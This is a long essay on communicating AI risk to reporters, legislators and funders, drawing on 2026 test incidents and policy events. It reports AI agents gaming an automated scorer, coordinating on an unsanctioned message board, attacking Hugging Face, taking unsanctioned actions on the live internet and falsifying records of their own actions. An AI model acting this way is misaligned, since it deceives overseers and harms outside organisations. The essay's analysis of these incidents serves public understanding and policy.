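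In July, before the simulation, AISI had run a real exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, so "nobody was harmed" would also be a poor summary of its experience with such behaviour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) handled this well, keeping "during testing" in the headline and explaining that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate cases.

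### A true number that misleads

In December AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had expected to withstand attack for much longer. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, gave the time of the newer model's fastest run out of 12. The median was about 15 hours, which Engadget reported further down in the article. That is still remarkably fast, so Engadget gained little by putting the fastest time in the headline.

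Engadget did not mention that a set-up error had given the models more access to the network than AISI intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explained the error clearly but made the test sound easier than it was by calling the network "small, weakly defended". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, AISI had used that description for an older test.

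Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gave the fullest account of the test's limits, with a separate section on what the results don't show. For example, no human defenders were watching the network, and it had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still urged organisations to act quickly, partly because many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

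### The Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also taking a test, but their target was real. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

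CyberScoop wrote in early August that the agents had been "attempting to solve a challenge", which was a natural assumption. The investigators later found that OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents had soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but they expected the automated scorer to notice, though it did not make the check they were worried about. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and not to steal the answers.

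A news report can mislead by making the agents' motive sound more innocent or more hostile than it was. "Trying to solve a challenge" makes the agents sound merely overeager, when many of them had given up on solving it and were trying to deceive the scorer. Fortune's headline, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), is fair, but some readers will take "rogue" to mean that the agents had turned against people. Wijk and colleagues found no sign of that in the reasoning they read about tampering with records, which was always about the scorer. They wrote that the attack "seemed" to have this motive, because they had inferred it from what the agents wrote while working. Human-like wording made little difference to readers in an experiment by Hou and her co-authors, but misstating the motive is a factual error regardless of wording.

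AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) is a good headline because it includes the number and the source of the claim. Adding the word "test" would have made it better. OpenAI called its own account *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which is too vague to show what kind of incident it was.

Readers also need something to compare the number 700 with. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most 3.5% of them took part in the attack. But most of the others never used the message board. Of the 533 agents active on it while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% quickly joined in. A reporter could truthfully write that a tiny minority of agents took part or that nearly all of those who had the chance did. The second is more useful for judging what such agents do when they find each other, but an honest reporter would give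 both.

The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. They succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked, always on a small scale. "AI agents faked their own records" is true, but without those details it suggests that investigators couldn't trust anything they read.

Reporters who call the investigation independent should explain its terms. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and suggested other changes, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reproduces a short summary from social media that puts the attempt to trick the scorer near the top, so even a reporter who read only that summary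 could have got the motive right.

An accurate report of the attack is alarming without exaggeration. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found each other, recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. Softening that to keep readers calm would be complacent. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Calling it a major warning shot is a reasonable judgement about what happened, but the claim that it might be the last is a forecast, which reporters should attribute to her.

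### Advice for reporters and researchers, and whether it works

The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, has guidelines for health and science reporters that would prevent many of these errors. It asks them to give the size and nature of a study, separate findings from interpretation, and make sure headlines do not mislead. METR has listed what investigators of AI incidents should establish, and reporters could ask the same questions. Those reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* include which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together.

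Some evidence suggests that press officers can improve. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that the share of releases that overstated causation fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015, just after Sumner and his co-authors published their findings. The publicity may have helped, but 2014 may also have been an unusually bad year, since the rate in 2011 was 19%.

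In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a trial on 312 press releases that nine British press offices sent them before publication. They randomly assigned each release to receive suggestions for matching its headline and main claims to the evidence, a sentence on whether the study could prove a cause, both, or neither. The press offices could refuse the changes, and they turned down 24 of the 59 suggested for main claims.

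News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories in the groups that received suggestions about claims and 52% in the others. The improvement was small, partly because many releases in the other groups were already careful. When the researchers compared the releases as published, the figures were 60% for careful releases and 32% for the rest. This larger difference is weaker evidence, because press offices that chose careful wording may have differed in other ways. With or without the suggestions, 55% of releases made the news, which should reassure researchers who fear that caution will reduce their coverage.

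News stories often dropped caveats that were separate from the main claim. Even when a press release explained whether the study could prove a cause, only 20% of the resulting stories did. An AI researcher should put the most important condition inside the main claim, where it is harder to cut. AISI put "in simulations" at the end of its title, and Help Net Security's headline left it out. "Simulated tests find GPT-6 Astra attacks outside targets more often than earlier models" would have been harder to shorten into a claim about real attacks.

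## Informing legislators and officials

Legislators and ministers can act on a warning about AI in ways that newspaper readers can't, but have very little time to listen to one. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) draws on her work briefing UK parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI. She reports that a member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks, and one staffer told her it was "only good for chicken recipes".

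In the United States, people who warn about AI often meet only with congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, draws on 50 to 70 such meetings that Orpheus had in May and June 2023. A staffer who listens to a warning for half an hour may have two minutes to repeat it to her boss, so the main point has to be simple enough for a non-expert to retell correctly.

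Politicians also want to know what they can do. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to say that he could go home "very aware and still not know what to do", as she recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out. A year later he told Politico that fear wasn't enough to write a law and he needed to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop" (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*).

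### Stories and facts by email

The best experiment on how to interest legislators in AI is Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices and invited them to a webinar. They randomly assigned each office to one of three kinds of email:

- **A narrative**, such as the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.
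- **Expert information**, with a fact sheet.
- **Background** on the think tank and a link to its website, as a control.

Each kind of email came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics, for six emails in all. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked the links and who registered for or attended the webinar.

Emails with narratives raised engagement by 34% compared with the control email, and emails with expert information raised it by 28%. The ethical version did as well as the economic one, and Schiff and Schiff say this was true regardless of party.

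These are relative increases, and the abstract doesn't give the base rate, the share of offices that engaged after the control email. That rate matters a great deal to anyone planning a campaign. If it were 10%, expert information would raise it to 12.8% and narratives to 13.4%. In groups of about 2,430 offices, 243 would engage after the control email, 311 after expert information and 326 after narratives. If it were 2%, the numbers would be 49, 62 and 65. In either case, the difference between narratives and expert information could easily be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that stories work better than facts.

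A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. The person clicking may have been an assistant, and an office can read about a wrongful arrest without changing its position on any bill. Some of the increase may be due to the links themselves, since a story is more tempting to click on than a think tank's home page.

The study took place about a year before ChatGPT appeared, when AI was new to most legislatures. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, so the same emails might get less engagement today. Schiff and Schiff also describe no examples about extinction. Their results are a good reason to include a true story in a briefing about present harms, but they don't show how legislators respond to warnings about superintelligence.

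### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI tells legislators plainly that superintelligence could cause human extinction. García Martínez began with no contacts in Parliament and got most of her early meetings by writing to strangers and following up persistently. She found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" on her own authority didn't work well, so she showed people the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories, which often surprised them. If they suspected company heads of hype, she pointed to Hinton and Bengio, and to employees who had risked their shares to speak out.

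She then compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that their products are safe before anyone uses them. Parliamentarians usually understood this. But unlike with bridges, there is no agreed way to test whether superintelligence is safe, so a rule that sounds like ordinary product safety could amount to a ban. ControlAI does want a ban, and it should say so when it uses the comparison.

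Some of her advice would improve any briefing. She tells campaigners to explain technical terms, admit when a question is outside their expertise, say how certain they are, and give every party the same message. Since the parliamentarian's interruption, she has also raised practical next steps earlier in conversations. This fits research on fear appeals, which found that messages worked better when they named a remedy.

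ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year and won the support of more than 110 UK lawmakers. The first figure includes parliamentarians from other countries, so the two figures don't give a success rate. García Martínez said in May 2025 that one in three of the lawmakers she had met supported the campaign. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, puts the UK rate at about one in two. He also credits the group's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

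Before the campaign began, parliamentarians and staff told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". More than 100 people signed, so that prediction was wrong.

It is much harder to say what caused the signatories to sign. People who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more interested in it than those who don't. News about AI was also increasing, and García Martínez herself names deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development as other reasons for the growing interest. By May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories after more than 160 meetings. If half of the meetings had each produced one signature, they would account for about 80 signatories, and the other 45 or so would have signed without being persuaded in a meeting.

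The statement is also milder than the campaign. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a priority, that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security", and that the UK should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A member of the governing party could sign it just to support a promise the government had already made, so it would be wrong to count all 125 signatories as supporters of a ban. The word "would" is also a problem because it presents as certain a claim that experts dispute.

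lgonza and a co-author, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compared the campaign with eight others in the UK and concluded that it was among the fastest. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they say so openly. Their figures support a more modest conclusion if you count only members of the House of Commons, whose signatures are probably the hardest to get. ControlAI won about 47 in 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, also averaged about 35 a year, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, won 87 in one year. Those campaigns had the advantage of a familiar issue, so ControlAI's record is still impressive for such a new one. But a comparison of campaigns on different subjects in different years can't show that the briefings caused the signatures.

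A randomized trial can test whether briefings change legislators' positions. Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he worked for a caucus in a southern US state legislature, met about 75 legislators and randomly varied which bills he briefed them on. He could then compare their positions on the bills he had briefed them on with their positions on the others. ControlAI could do something similar by listing 100 parliamentarians who had agreed to meet, briefing a random half in spring and the rest in autumn, and comparing what the two halves said and signed over the summer.

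### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and his colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report* for the same kind of audience, but unlike a campaign, the report recommends no particular policy. Some 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, nominated experts to advise on it.

That makes it easy for officials to cite. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said the first edition warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. García Martínez quotes his speech to show lawmakers that the government takes loss of control seriously. Kyle added that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". That was a political judgement, since a review of the evidence can't determine how much a government should give up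 to avoid a risk.

The report's neutrality also limits its usefulness. A legislator who has read it will know more about the danger and the arguments, but may still not know what to do. ControlAI offers an immediate answer, but many experts reject it. An adviser could use the report for the evidence and separately present several policies, with the case for and against each.

### What US state committees wrote

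Many American states have set up committees to study AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found 31 of them and analysed the 18 that had published reports. For each of nine areas, such as health or education, the researchers gave a report 0 points if it didn't mention AI's benefits, 1 if it mentioned them briefly and 2 if it discussed them in depth. They scored the discussion of risks the same way.

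Benefits scored higher than risks overall. For government services, the 18 reports together scored 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks. For health, the scores were 23 and 17. For agriculture, no committee mentioned any risk.

Migineishvili and colleagues also compared the reports with 65 documents in a database of research on AI risks. These are some of the results:

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of committee reports |
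|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| AI that works worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes | 48% | 0% |

The fourth figure for the committees appears as 13% elsewhere in the paper, but 16% is closer to a possible result, since three of the 18 reports would be about 16.7%.

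The reports cover discrimination and fraud but not extinction, so worry about extinction clearly did not distract the committees from those harms. Attention to those harms could have distracted them from extinction, but there are more innocent explanations for the omission. State committees mostly deal with state services and jobs, and 11 of the 18 wanted to help their economies grow. Nearly all the reports came out between 2023 and 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The researchers also acknowledge that they compared general reports with documents chosen because they list risks, which makes some difference inevitable.

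Even so, a reader who learns about the benefits in depth and the risks in passing will probably underestimate the risks. One likely reason for the uneven coverage is whom the committees heard from. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outsiders, 19 of them from industry and three from civic groups. In the UK, lgonza and a co-author found a similar imbalance in meetings about AI between ministers and outsiders at the government's technology department, counting almost nine industry voices for each one from outside industry.

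Several committees recommended little beyond further study. This is common in state legislatures, where about a quarter of AI bills only create task forces, studies or reports (Langehennig and Roney, 2026, *Regulate, Promote, or Study*). A request for a study is easy to grant, so anyone who asks for one should say what decision it is meant to inform.

### Two meetings in Congress with sceptics

In December 2023 the US Senate held a forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, argued in her statement against the phrase "God-like AI", which an investor had popularised that spring. She thought that religious language polarised people and made it harder to deal with risks in good faith. She compared the fear of AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle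 accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

She was right about the language, but the comparison is weak. Physicists could answer the black hole fear with evidence, because cosmic rays had struck the Earth with even greater energy for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody has comparable evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

Omaar told senators they couldn't know which experts were right about the danger of AI, and proposed an institute to define human-level AI, develop tests for it and plan a response in case somebody built it. The proposal was useful because senators could fund it whatever they thought of the risk. She also doubted that a panel modelled on the IPCC would work for AI, since it might find only a "brittle consensus in a thin research environment". Bengio and his colleagues have largely avoided that problem by reporting disagreements instead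 of settling them.

ITIF's founder, Robert Atkinson, faced the question more directly at a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". "I don't think it's going to kill us," Atkinson replied, adding that the government should seriously fund safety research, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press report from Rep. Dave Min's office. Atkinson answered calmly and made a request, but he gave Crane no idea how confident he was.

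The roundtable also shows that legislators divide their attention among many subjects. Members asked about government secrets in chatbots, fake pornography, military AI, energy use and how to attract AI companies to their districts. A briefer who prepares only for questions about extinction will have little to offer most members.

### Hinton's briefing

Senator Bernie Sanders organised two events in 2026 with people who were much more worried. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reported that all four speakers at a public panel in April agreed that warnings such as Hinton's, which put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, were not overstated. An audience could easily have concluded that experts agree about this, though many researchers give far lower estimates. Including one sceptic on the panel would have corrected that impression.

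On 16 September Sanders held a private briefing for members of Congress. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Cotra was a particularly good choice because she could use the agents' own records to describe what they had done.

Afterwards, reporters asked Hinton how long Congress had to act. "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He called the break-in a "little Chernobyl" and said AI would get out of control "unless we do something". The comparison is more apt than it sounds, because the Chernobyl disaster also began with a safety test, though unlike the break-in it killed people.

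Hinton's deadline is harder to assess. He said that many researchers now expect superintelligence within a few years, so he may have meant that safeguards take time to build. The Korean broadcaster SBS (2026) turned his answer into a forecast, stating in its headline that without safeguards, people will probably lose control within a year. Hinton could have prevented this by adding one sentence about when he expected the danger itself and how likely he thought it was.

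The closed Capitol briefing was not a formal hearing, so there was no transcript or sworn testimony, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren said afterwards that only the last few minutes remained to gain meaningful control over agents that were starting to copy themselves. Outsiders can't tell whether a speaker told her that or she misunderstood. Privacy may help politicians ask basic questions, but speakers can still avoid this problem by publishing their slides or a written summary.

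Sanders had invited both parties, but SBS reports that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came. Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity would be worth taking seriously. The low turnout may have had more to do with the host than the subject. *How new issues become polarized*, a study that included a survey of 129 state legislators, cites deference to nonpartisan experts as one reason early compromises on AI were common. A briefing with one host from each party would be easier for members of both to attend.

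A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. The briefing can't have prompted the bill, because Sanders had announced his plan the day before the briefing, according to WVIA's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already raised the main objection, that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Johnson stated this warning as a certainty, but it needs evidence as much as Hinton's does. Anyone who briefs a legislator should expect to hear it and have an answer ready.

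The Hugging Face break-in gave Lieu the specific harm he had asked for. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded with a bill that would require developers of powerful AI models to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the government order a shutdown if necessary. A senator can question a company without colleagues' agreement, and Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

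### What a sound briefing contains

Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, says Congress is "hungry for technical expertise" and recommends writing a one-page brief and, ideally, delivering it in person. Her advice comes from a year in a Senate office and not from an experiment, but it suits people with so little time. A brief on Lieu's bill might begin like this:

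> In July, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, although OpenAI had tried to keep them isolated. No AI system is known to have escaped human control permanently, and experts disagree widely about whether one ever will. This bill would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. A shutdown might not stop an agent that had copied itself to computers the developer doesn't control. We ask the congresswoman to co-sponsor the bill, or to ask OpenAI how quickly it could have stopped these agents.

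The example combines a story with facts because Schiff and Schiff found that both attract attention. It includes a harm and a remedy, as Lieu wanted, along with the remedy's limits. The congresswoman can choose between two requests, and she can carry out the second even if she dislikes the bill.

The rest of the page should give the range of expert estimates, the strongest argument against the bill, and who paid for the brief. If its authors really want a ban on superintelligence, they should say that too. A staffer will probably find out anyway, and she is more likely to invite them back if she hears it from them first.

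## How public understanding affects research funding and law

The warnings of 2014 and 2015 led to research funding long before legislation. Four days after the 2015 open letter appeared, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced that Elon Musk would give $10 million for the kind of research the letter recommended. No American state passed a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models until 2025.

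### Musk's $10 million

When Musk made the pledge, he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and added that he agreed with them. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) presents the letter's signatures as his reason for giving. They can't have been the whole reason, because Musk had called AI the biggest existential threat three months earlier and sat on FLI's advisory board. The letter probably helped by making the cause respectable, since he could now point to the heads of leading laboratories. Public alarm seems to have had little to do with his pledge.

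Nearly 300 applicants asked FLI for grants. On 1 July 2015 it announced 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million over up to three years, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, contributed $1,186,000 of the $7 million. FLI kept about $4 million of Musk's money for whichever areas proved most promising.

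The grants covered almost as wide a range of subjects as the research document attached to the letter. Three teams worked on how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them, and another worked on systems that explain their decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received a grant to study superintelligence, and a Stanford researcher received one to study AI's effect on the economy. The sums in Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* range from $136,000 for a study of how to keep autonomous weapons under human control to $1.5 million for a policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge. A Terminator film came out that week, and the headline fit the film better than it fit these projects. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said the Terminator scenario distracted people from the real issues.

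One of the smallest grants may have had the largest effect on public debate. AI Impacts received $49,310 and another $8,700 from an Oxford institute, together enough to employ a part-time researcher until September 2016 (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). The group's later surveys produced the estimates of extinction risk that campaigners quote and critics dispute.

### Safety funding in 2026

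Open Philanthropy now calls itself Coefficient Giving and is by far the largest funder of AI safety. In 2026 it expects to give more than 140 times as much as FLI awarded in 2015. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, estimates what each funder gave in 2025 and will give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
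| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals are rough because many of the figures are what Manifund calls best guesses, and some money is counted twice when funders give through each other. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 is lower than Manifund's because it leaves out a fund for other global catastrophic risks. Coefficient says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026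 alone.

Coefficient says that by that August it had been speeding up its grantmaking for a year and a half, and large grants take time to prepare. The growth had therefore started well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, just before August. The break-in may still have made donors more willing to give.

The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and promised to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) explains that the money will also go to medical research, jobs and community programmes, so calling it $1 billion for safety overstates it. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes products for young users and protection against biological threats as well as model safety.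 By November it had not published a list of these grants. In 2024 it gave away about $7.6 million, including just under $2 million in two AI safety grants.

Governments have spent less on safety research than the largest donors have. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave 60 projects in eight countries its first grants for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The fund has over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A government can evidently fund safety research without frightening the public. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the research without mentioning catastrophe, saying that lack of trust was one of the biggest barriers to people adopting AI and that this research "tackles this head-on".

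In 2025 the funders in Manifund's table gave about one dollar to AI safety for every thousand dollars that companies and investors put into AI worldwide. This excludes AI companies' own safety spending, which outsiders can't easily measure.

### How funders affect what people say

Much of the new funding for AI safety may come from people who got rich from AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked future giving of $40 billion a year to two stock-market listings. That is more than 20 times what the funders in the table expected to give in 2026, so it is best treated as a guess about what new shareholders might do. But the field does depend on AI wealth, which is awkward for anyone who takes the money and then warns the public about the companies it came from.

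Some funders have tried to limit conflicts of interest. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz moved their stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, into a non-profit vehicle. Coefficient said in October 2026 that when it invests in AI companies, it will donate the shares to a malaria charity by default. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees.

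Funders can also discourage alarmism directly. The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds says it does not want to recommend funding work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". In October the fund withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. A rule like this may stop some reckless campaigning, but it also gives everyone who depends on the fund a reason to speak more mildly than they think the evidence warrants.

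### Whether alarm cost AI research its support

Many AI researchers disliked the warnings of 2014 and 2015 partly because their field had lost its funding before. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and agencies largely stopped paying for it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that AI had not delivered what its researchers promised, and most British universities lost their funding for it. Funding collapsed again in the late 1980s, when companies found that the "expert systems" they had bought were expensive to maintain.

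Each of those collapses followed exaggerated promises about what AI would do, not exaggerated warnings. The history is still relevant because a warning that superintelligence will arrive in three years is also a claim about what AI will be able to do. If it doesn't arrive, funders may conclude that the whole field is hype.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) said that unnecessary panic about AI could hold back the field by discouraging public and private investment (ITIF 2016). In December 2015, it had invited the public to vote on ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, including people who campaigned against autonomous weapons and a governor who vetoed radio chips in driving licences (ITIF 2015). "Alarmists" about an AI apocalypse won with 27% of the vote. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that Elon Musk took the field "two steps back" whenever he described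 AI development as summoning the demon.

*Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a blog post for the computing society ACM's Ubiquity, called the award dumb. Winning 27% of an online vote among ten options proves little about AI, but ITIF's argument was serious and included a prediction that people can now check.

Private investment in AI companies worldwide rose from $25.4 billion in 2015 to $33.8 billion in 2016 and $53.7 billion in 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By 2025 it had reached $581.7 billion, about 23 times the 2015 figure. These totals combine mergers, minority stakes, private funding and share offerings.

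The total fell by 30% in 2022 and another 21% in 2023. The first fall came before the open letters of 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. About three-quarters of the second fall was in mergers and acquisitions, when interest rates were high and companies in many industries were spending less on such deals. Funding for generative AI, which the letters were about, rose sharply in 2023.

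Public funding is harder to trace because the US government did not count its AI research spending by agency until 2019. In that first count, the budget request for 2020 included $973.5 million for non-military research (AIwire, 2019). The request for 2021 was $1.5 billion, which was 34.4% more than Congress had approved for 2020, according to the *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Later NITRD figures are $3.12 billion for 2023, $2.98 billion for 2024 and a request for $3.32 billion for 2025. Some of the growth comes from counting more programmes.

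Congress cut the whole budget of the National Science Foundation, one of the main funders, in 2024, which explains that year's 5% dip better than the extinction warnings of 2023 do. The larger threat came in 2025, with proposed cuts to the foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. Fortune (2025) warned that these cuts, which applied to science in general, would damage AI research.

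There are signs that warnings about AI increased investment in it. ITIF could reply that investment would have grown even faster without the warnings, and nobody can rule that out. But Tuna and Moskovitz became interested in AI because of its risks. Their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. At the time, each company presented itself as the careful way to build AI. Fear of AI therefore helped fund two of the companies that have done most to speed it up, so warnings don't always slow a technology down.

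### Support for regulation and salience

For years, polls have found large majorities in favour of regulating AI. In FLI's October 2025 poll, about three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, more like the rules for medicines than industry self-regulation. FLI campaigns for such rules, but other pollsters have found similar majorities. In the 2026 polls, about eight in ten Americans also called it highly important to keep AI under human control.

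People can easily call AI highly important when asked about it alone. AI scores much lower on salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. In the 2026 poll that Jain reports, only 6% of American voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

A hypothetical district shows why a politician would care more about the 6% than about the large majorities. Suppose 75,000 of its 100,000 voters want strict rules for AI and 25,000 don't. Most of them will vote on the cost of living or out of party loyalty. But 4% of the supporters would change their vote over AI, and so would 12% of the opponents, some of whom work for AI companies or own their shares. A politician who backs the rules would gain 3,000 votes and lose 3,000, so she would be no better off despite the three-to-one majority. If 8% of the supporters would change their vote instead of 4%, she would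 gain 6,000 votes and lose 3,000, even though nobody had changed their opinion of the rules.

Low public attention also affects who takes part in writing a law. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, cites the political scientist William Gormley, who used the phrase "board room politics" for complex subjects that few voters follow. Officials and companies settle such matters among themselves. A company's lobbyist reads every draft of an AI bill, but most voters who told a pollster they wanted strong rules will never hear if the bill is weakened.

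This gives campaigners a reason to exaggerate. Support is hard to raise from 75%, and they may expect a more frightening message to make AI a higher priority for the public, though nobody has shown that it would. Most experiments on AI messages measured concern or willingness to act, not whether people ranked AI higher among their priorities.

Experts and the public disagree more about AI's likely effects than about regulating it. In Pew's April 2025 report, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 58% of the public and 56% of the experts were more worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. Politicians should therefore not assume that experts who are optimistic about AI want it unregulated.

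### Whether Congress follows the public

Schiff tried to measure whether the public influences what members of Congress pay attention to. He collected 4.9 million tweets from 2017 to 2019 with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 articles about AI from The New York Times. He sorted them by whether they mentioned innovation, ethics or international competition, then checked week by week whether a rise in one group's posts went with a rise in another's.

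When public posts about AI rose by one standard deviation (a fairly large but not unusual rise), Congress's posts about AI rose to about 22% above their weekly average. A similar rise in posts by Congress was associated with only a 2% increase in posts by the public, so the influence seems to have run mainly from the public to Congress. A second method, which tested whether changes in one group's posts came before changes in the other's, gave similar results. Public attention accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

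Schiff also looked at each subject separately:

| Subject of the posts | Extra posts by Congress | P value |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 |
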